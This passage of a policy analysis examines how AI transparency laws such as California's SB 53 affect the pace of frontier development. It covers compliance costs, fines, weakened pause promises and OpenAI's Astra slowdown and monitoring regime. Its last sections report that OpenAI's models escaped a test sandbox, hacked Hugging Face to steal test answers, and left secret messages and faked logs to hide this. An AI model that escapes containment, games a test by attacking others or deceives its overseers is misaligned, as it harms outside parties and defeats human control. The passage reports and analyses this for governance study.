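Disclosure alone is a weak basis for such trust. Suppose Larkspur, with a capability of 1.5, and Teasel, with 1.2, both promise complete safety. Teasel would be certain to lose if it kept its promise, so it would be tempted to break it. SB 53 makes breaking a published promise illegal, but Teasel could change the promise and tell the public up to 30 days later. Larkspur would have to allow for that. Teasel's public framework could also reveal that its safeguards are weaker than Larkspur expected, which would give Larkspur a reason to weaken its own.

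*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such sharing can sometimes reduce the danger, but the transparency laws don't provide for any exchange. How much they calm the race probably depends on whether developers already want to slow down and need evidence that others will too. They are likely to have almost no calming effect on a developer determined to win.

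### Legal certainty and customers

A transparency law can also help developers by making the rules more predictable. The three state laws are similar enough for a company to reuse most of one state's documents in the others. Its lawyers spend less time preparing for fifty different laws, and investors have less reason to fear that one state will suddenly block a product. Some of this benefit would disappear if the states later added stricter requirements.

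Customers may also find it easier to buy a model when its developer has documented the risks. A hospital that has hesitated to use AI might accept a published risk assessment or, from 2028, an Illinois audit as part of its own checks. Suppose this raised a developer's revenue by 2% and the developer spent the increase on computing power. If its models improved 2% faster as a result, the developer would gain about a week of progress a year. Even that estimate is generous, because progress also depends on researchers and ideas.

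### Do the rules favour the largest firms?

Writing a framework costs a small company roughly as much as it costs a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

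By August 2026, OpenAI was asking for stricter rules. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, though he said they might be needed anyway. The rules would also burden large companies. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The current law does little to shield established developers from new competitors. SB 53 requires frameworks and risk summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up can avoid the most expensive paperwork until it is a substantial business. The cost of a basic report is unlikely to deter a company that can afford a frontier training run.

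Even if the rules drove some companies out, development might not speed up. The survivors could hire their researchers and buy their chips, but would have fewer rivals pushing them to hurry. In the race model, fewer competitors usually means less danger. With the same settings as in the first Larkspur example, the risk of disaster is about 67% with five teams, whether or not they know one another's capabilities. With two teams, it falls to 42% if capabilities are public and 33% if they are private.

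## Compliance costs and fines compared with laboratory budgets

A transparency law could slow a developer through the cost of paperwork or fines. For a leading laboratory, both are tiny compared with revenue, except for the largest fines the European Union can impose. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing from November of that year, or about $185 million a day and $128,000 a minute.

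### What the paperwork costs

California's lawmakers had little idea what SB 53 would cost developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a fiscal analysis of an earlier draft, covered only the state's own costs. The EU's official impact assessment doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, because legislators added them after it was published in 2021.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports rough estimates from several leading chatbots, which were asked to read New York's RAISE bill and say how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest first-year figure is about a year and a half of one person's work. The version they read still included annual audits and a ban on unreasonably risky models,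 so complying with the amended act probably takes less time.

These figures are guesses, since the chatbots had no timesheets to work from. Rinehart had tried the same method a few months earlier on a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the most it expected. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three chatbots gave first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Business groups told the department that its figure was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer.

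Rinehart called his estimates "heroic", but official estimates can be inaccurate too. A federal review he cites found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

Compliance costs would be small relative to Anthropic's revenue even if these estimates were far too low. If complying with New York's law took as many hours as the highest chatbot estimate, and each hour cost $1,000, the first year would cost $2.8 million, or 22 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. That hourly rate is about ten times the wage economists assumed for lawyers when they assessed California's privacy rules. If the work took ten times as long, it would cost less than four hours of revenue.

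The extra cost is lower still for companies that already did much of what the law requires. In a letter supporting an earlier draft of SB 53, Encode (2025) and its co-sponsors called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize existing practice. These supporters wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to play down its cost, but the leading laboratories did already publish much of the required information.

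The European code probably costs more to comply with than the state laws, because it requires a full risk assessment and a detailed report for each of the most advanced models. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would equal six and a half hours of Anthropic's revenue.

### Audits and regulators' fees

According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, Illinois's law will require no significant new spending for more than a year from developers that already comply with California's and New York's laws. The annual audits start in 2028, but the firm doesn't estimate their price. Financial auditors may know little about AI safety, and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit, so the firm expects few auditors to qualify at first, which could push up fees.

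METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic gives some idea of how long an outside review can take, although METR was measuring research speed rather than legal compliance. If 20 auditors worked full-time for eleven weeks at $500 an hour, the audit would cost $4.4 million, or 34 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws. New York's office will mainly receive and review reports, so it will probably cost less than $20 million a year. Even at $20 million, five developers splitting the bill equally would each pay $4 million. California's Legislative Analyst's Office expected costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year for a proposed state commission with much broader powers, including evaluating planned increases in AI capability and issuing emergency orders.

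### How large the fines can be

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The fine depends on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million per violation.

The earlier draft allowed fines of up to $10 million, depending on the risk of harm and whether the developer knew it was breaking the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the final vote, lists the cut to $1 million among several changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called $1 million excessive for a possible "paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days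 to correct a violation before facing a fine.

New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, according to Wilson Sonsini, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer can also be fined for ignoring the Commission's requests for information or refusing it access to a model.

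Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act specifies how to count violations. SB 53's penalty clause, which Morrison Foerster reproduces almost word for word, sets a maximum "per violation", but if a developer goes 90 days without publishing its framework, a court could treat that as one violation or as 90. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a separate daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement, which suggests that New York's legislators did not mean the larger fines to build up daily. If California's did, 90 maximum fines would come to $90 million, about 12 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

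The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of Anthropic and of a company just large enough to face the states' heaviest duties.

| Maximum fine | Anthropic, at $17 billion a quarter | Developer with $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 8 minutes of revenue | 18 hours of revenue |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 23 minutes | 2 days |
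| 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if higher (EU) | 11 days | At least 11 days |

The European figure for Anthropic holds only if its revenue is steady. The AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, so a company whose revenue had grown fivefold since then would pay only about two days of its current revenue.

The state fines are small compared with the cost of training a model, as well as with revenue. The comparison with revenue may make them look too small, because a company has to spend most of its revenue on salaries, chips and electricity. Encode and its co-sponsors said developers were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to train their most advanced models. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for repeat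 offences. If computing accounted for the whole $1 billion, those fines would have been $100 million and $300 million, large enough to make a company reconsider the size of its next run.

### A fine against a week's delay

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer with $3 billion in annual revenue, has promised in its framework that outside experts will test each new model's hacking ability before release. Its flagship model is due out on Monday, but the experts need another week. Larkspur expects the delay to cost it $10 million in profit, because some customers will sign contracts with its rival Teasel instead.

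If Larkspur launches on Monday, it breaks its framework and risks a $1 million fine in California. If there is a 20% chance that the attorney general finds out, sues and wins the maximum, the expected fine is $200,000, a fiftieth of what the delay would cost. Avoiding that expected fine would justify waiting about three and a half hours for the experts, but not a week. Even if the $1 million fine were certain, it would cost far less than waiting the week.

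Larkspur could commit a second violation by claiming in its transparency report that the tests were complete. But even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine for each violation, it would take ten such fines to match the cost of the delay.

In the EU, skipping the test might also breach the AI Act's duty to assess risks, for which Larkspur could be fined up to $90 million. Larkspur would do better to wait if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 11%. The Commission might well choose a much smaller fine for a first offence, although it could also restrict the model's sale in Europe.

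The fine under California's law gives Larkspur almost no financial reason to delay, though the company would also have to consider legal fees and bad publicity. Many companies would wait without comparing the costs, because their executives want to keep the promise or their lawyers insist on it.

The 20% chance of a fine is my assumption, and the real figure may be lower. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, to handle incident reports, investigations and enforcement under the earlier draft of SB 53. Legislators then gave the job of handling incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, says that enforcement staff at the department might cost "in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum", which would pay for only a few people.

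### Fines so far

No fine is known to have been imposed under any of these laws. New York and Illinois cannot impose any until January 2027, and the European Commission had announced none by early December 2026. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026. Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three state laws, published that July, gives California's maximum penalty but mentions no one who had paid it. The attorney general has to win a fine in court, so a lawsuit filed in the law's first months might still be undecided.

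The lack of fines so far may mean that developers are complying or that officials have not discovered their violations. Either way, a laboratory planning a release in late 2026 has no past penalty to indicate how strict the courts would be.

### Researchers' time and days before release

Staff time may be a better measure of the burden than money, since a rich laboratory can pay a fine more easily than it can replace a senior researcher or recover a lost week. If a few people decide which experiments to run, even modest paperwork could delay research by occupying them.

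Hard evidence is scarce, but the chatbots' estimates for New York give a rough upper limit on the delay. Suppose a laboratory's progress depends on 50 senior researchers, who together work 100,000 hours a year. If they did all 2,810 hours of compliance work themselves, they would lose 2.8% of their time. If progress slowed by the same proportion, the laboratory would lose about ten days in the first year and at most six days in each later year. The real loss should be much smaller, because lawyers, policy staff and safety teams can do most of the writing, and AI models can help them.

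Incident reports may be more disruptive because of their timing. The business groups that opposed parts of SB 53 complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. New York will allow only 72 hours, and the engineers who understand the problem will probably still be trying to fix it then. The developer can send a short first report and amend it later, so reporting might take a few people away from their work for a day or two.

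Testing before release takes much longer than paperwork. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the act, describes how competition could shorten that testing. In his example, one company spends six months on safety testing while another spends three and launches first. The slower company loses customers and cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how a law might delay releases without adding new tests, by stopping companies from dropping the ones they already do.

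SB 53 can have that effect only for tests that a developer has promised in its framework. The same limit applies to safeguards, such as those OpenAI said had delayed its research in August 2026.

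## Whether a published safety framework binds the company that wrote it

The requirement that a large developer follow its own framework is the part of SB 53 most likely to slow it. But a company can avoid being bound by a strict promise by deleting it, reading it narrowly, or keeping it out of the document that the law covers. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had between them done all three. Yet in August, OpenAI slowed work on its most advanced model, much as it had promised in its framework.

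### How a company changes its framework

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. The act doesn't define "material" or set any standard for the justification, so a company could justify a change by saying that its competitors' safeguards were weaker. The act also doesn't stop a change from taking effect before it is published, though a court might decide that the old version binds the company until then.

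Amending a framework doesn't excuse an earlier breach. Suppose Larkspur has promised to halt training if its model can break into a power grid. Tests show on 1 March that the model can, but Larkspur keeps training it and doesn't delete the promise until 8 March. The attorney general could still seek a fine for the week in between. To avoid this, Larkspur has to predict when the model will reach the limit, which shouldn't be hard if its staff test the model regularly during training.

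SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements doesn't cover a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company that sincerely misread a commitment in its framework could therefore still be liable, and a judge would have to decide what the commitment meant.

A company's internal rules may slow changes to its safety framework more than the law requires. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the framework the company wrote for SB 53, and material changes go to a safety committee of the board. But the executives who want to train the next model can propose those changes.

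### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, later versions kept that commitment through 2025.

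Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic argued in the new text that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, about one every five weeks, so revising a framework is evidently not much of a burden.

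Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). If a dangerous test result would delay the company by months, its testers have a reason to interpret ambiguous results as safe. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, his argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow development through self-written promises, because a stricter promise gives the company more reason to find that it doesn't apply.

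OpenAI kept a promise to halt but gave itself several exits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised in April of that year, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for hacking if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help;
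- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that are good enough. On a literal reading, OpenAI could resume development after writing these down but before putting them in place. However, another clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

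The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards without amending the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 revision, judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

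Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, reports that in August 2025 xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Although the limit was precise, it did little to restrain xAI while the company could decide which models it covered. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model, so the episode doesn't show how the company would behave if it could be fined.

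Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google published its account of the model's risks a week late, but it may still have done the testing on time.

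According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and "weakened" is a matter of judgement, but Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 supports the finding about that company.

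### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its framework under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High for hacking at launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model with that rating on a large scale internally. These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

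*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had already made this argument in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

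The wording favours the complaint. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk from a High model, but the list of required safeguards beside that description doesn't make autonomy a condition. A separate table links autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards, which gives OpenAI's reading some support.

OpenAI had weaker support for its claim that the model lacked autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that this would not have been adequate if the framework required a full safeguards report. The case therefore depended almost entirely on what the framework meant.

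OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action had become public by early December 2026. The complaint caused no known delay to the model, which was already on sale when the Midas Project complained.

A company may find it easier to reinterpret a promise than to amend it, because it has to publish its reasons for any material amendment. If it claims the promise always meant something narrower, it can argue that it has changed nothing. A judge could reject that argument, but only after the attorney general had brought a case.

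### A separate document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their most demanding promises from the documents they wrote to comply with SB 53. Anthropic published its compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic (2026) called the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0.

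OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its frontier AI framework under California's law. The top tier for hacking, Tier 3, is defined almost exactly like Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the new framework omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels until it has reduced them. If the risks are acceptable, the company may approve the model for "continued development and internal use".

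That last phrase could still limit training, since it implies that OpenAI should not approve further development if the risks are unacceptable. But OpenAI judges what is acceptable, and the phrase is much easier to satisfy than a plain instruction to stop. A prosecutor could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is part of the binding document, because OpenAI states that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would probably answer that its announcement described the Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

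In February, Nolan reported that California law made OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding, but by July she was describing the company's Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements still partly covers voluntary promises. If OpenAI advertised a promise to halt that it had secretly decided to ignore, the attorney general could sue over the deception. But a company that made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind would have a good defence.

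SB 53 gives a company a reason to put its strictest promises where the duty to comply doesn't apply, and two of the leading developers have done so. This seriously weakens the case that the law slows development. The promises are still public, however, so critics can compare them with the companies' conduct.

### How OpenAI slowed work on Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide what its promise to halt meant in practice for Astra, a then-unreleased model. Other OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved, but the hack had already disrupted the company's research when Astra's test results came in.

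| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, immediately after the hack | Stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each task before allowing it to resume |
| After the hack, exact dates unpublished | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and paused work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
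| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that it planned to release the model soon |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI let training and testing continue in isolated environments with restricted network access but paused other tasks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a "significant number" of Astra tasks were still paused on 18 August. Safety research was to move to the new environments first.

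OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems to investigate. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and testing.

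The company estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This could slow development more than the two-week pause did. If a laboratory uses half its computing power to run models that need monitoring, monitoring would raise the computing power it needs for the same work by 10%, so it would get about 9% less work from the same chips. Over a year, it would lose about 33 days of computing, more than twice as long as the pause. The effect on progress could be smaller if the laboratory bought more chips or cut its less useful experiments.

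By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from further tests that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for a release that initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. OpenAI has since released Astra to the public, and by November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

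### What caused the pause

The July hack is the best explanation for the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause came after the hack and was meant to harden the company's training systems. A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The timing also fits, because the slowdown was probably under way before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. Axios reported that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier in the week of 7 August that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

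OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That remark was about the safeguards, which OpenAI might have planned anyway. The company also had an obvious interest in presenting the slowdown as good planning rather than a response to its own failure.

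The Preparedness Framework explains the restrictions that applied only to Astra better than the hack does. Astra had not hacked anyone, and OpenAI imposed the extra monitoring and the strictest security controls because the model might meet the framework's Critical threshold. Without that threshold, the company might still have tightened security after the hack, but it would have had less reason to treat Astra differently from its other models. The hack and the framework probably both led to the hold on the largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra.

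There is little sign that the law caused any of it. None of OpenAI's three posts about Astra mentions a legal duty to pause, and the framework it wrote for SB 53 has no instruction to halt. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily". The company's European promise to proceed only if the risks were acceptable may have influenced it, since the Commission had gained its enforcement powers five days before the finding. American officials were also pressing OpenAI. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent it a multistate letter complaining that the company had failed to check whether its test environment was isolated. Such pressure may have encouraged caution, but it was a response to the hack rather than to anything OpenAI had disclosed under SB 53.

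The Astra delay doesn't refute the view that these laws leave the pace of development unchanged, because no known legal duty forced it. It does count against the idea that a self-written framework is always worthless. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay while its competitors kept working, and it did not publicly invoke the clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival moves first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its own guardrails good enough to prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause.

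### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's conduct fits a generous reading of its framework better than a literal one. The framework calls for a halt to "further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August the company paused only the work that failed its new controls, and other Astra training continued over the following weeks while it was still defining some of those controls. Read literally, the framework would have required all Astra training to stop until the controls were fully defined.

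OpenAI could answer that the halt did not apply yet, because in early August it had found only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it made the formal designation, the safeguards were in place. But the company's usual practice was more cautious. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out, and its Frontier Governance Framework describes the same precaution. Applied to Astra, that practice would have started the halt on 7 August.

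The promise may also have applied earlier, to the models behind the July hack. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety advocates argued those models already met the Critical definition, since they had used previously unknown flaws to attack another company without human direction. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but pointed to a loophole: the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the hack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It later deactivated the unreleased model and continued to rate the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

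OpenAI missed one of its own expectations more clearly. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the existing definitions.

Sceptics of self-written rules would predict a rewrite just when a limit starts to constrain the company. OpenAI described the rewrite as an extension, with safeguards earlier in training and stronger evidence that models behave as intended. If the new version drops the promise to halt, the sceptics will have been right about OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If the Preparedness Framework falls outside SB 53, as OpenAI's two-document arrangement suggests, the company could drop the promise without the public justification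 the law requires.

### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research bears more directly on the pace of development. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low, though it said Anthropic's original evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

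Anthropic is not known to have paused training after reaching the threshold, and it introduced a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month. Its original policy required a pause if safeguards were inadequate. In February, however, Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause, and SB 53 did not restore it, so reaching the threshold no longer carried that consequence.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would impose a delay on every leading laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its own pause, which was that a company acting alone would only fall behind. By that reasoning, a framework that binds one company at a time is the wrong way to slow the field.

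## What incident reports and whistleblowers bring to light

Outsiders depend on incident reports and on employees who speak up to learn what has gone wrong inside a laboratory, because a published framework only shows what the developer intends to do. That information could slow development if it led officials, directors or customers to demand that the developer stop some of its work. But California's position is that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known incident so far, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

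### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under the full text in AGORA, SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
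4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone suffers harm. A foreign government could steal the weights of a company's best model, and the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. Earlier drafts were broader, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the limitation to actual harm among the changes legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

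New York and Illinois define the incidents the same way California does but will allow 72 hours to report them, while California allows 15 days. In all three states, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly may never have anything to report.

An incident report can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. According to LawAI, the Office of Emergency Services can't use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office must produce an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

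### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

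About 1,200 agents took part in the escape, and 700 of them then joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

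Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and published an account on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, namely GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had never meant to release.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it in California

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared these events with SB 53's definitions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the first three kinds of incident because none of the required harm had occurred. They then examined the fourth definition one element at a time.

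It was unclear at first whether the models had deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Public accounts in July didn't reveal whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a review of the incident that provided better evidence. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI relied on such logs to see what its models were doing, so faking them looks like deception in any ordinary sense of the word.

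The second requirement is that the deception happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and nothing suggests it was testing whether the models would deceive their developer and attack an outside company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. Under the broader reading, a company could avoid reporting almost any escape that began during a test.

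The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena consider the incident far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One could argue that it still qualifies, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's models did both on a smaller scale. But OpenAI could reply that the attack only revealed an ability its models already had, and an increase in the risk of mass casualties is difficult to prove.

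LawAI also points out that public data don't confirm that the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer, SB 53 would encourage OpenAI to report that model's behaviour but wouldn't require it to.

The state sided with OpenAI. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. A court could disagree, but the attorney general would have trouble winning a fine over a missing report when the office that receives the reports thinks none was due.

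### How the public found out

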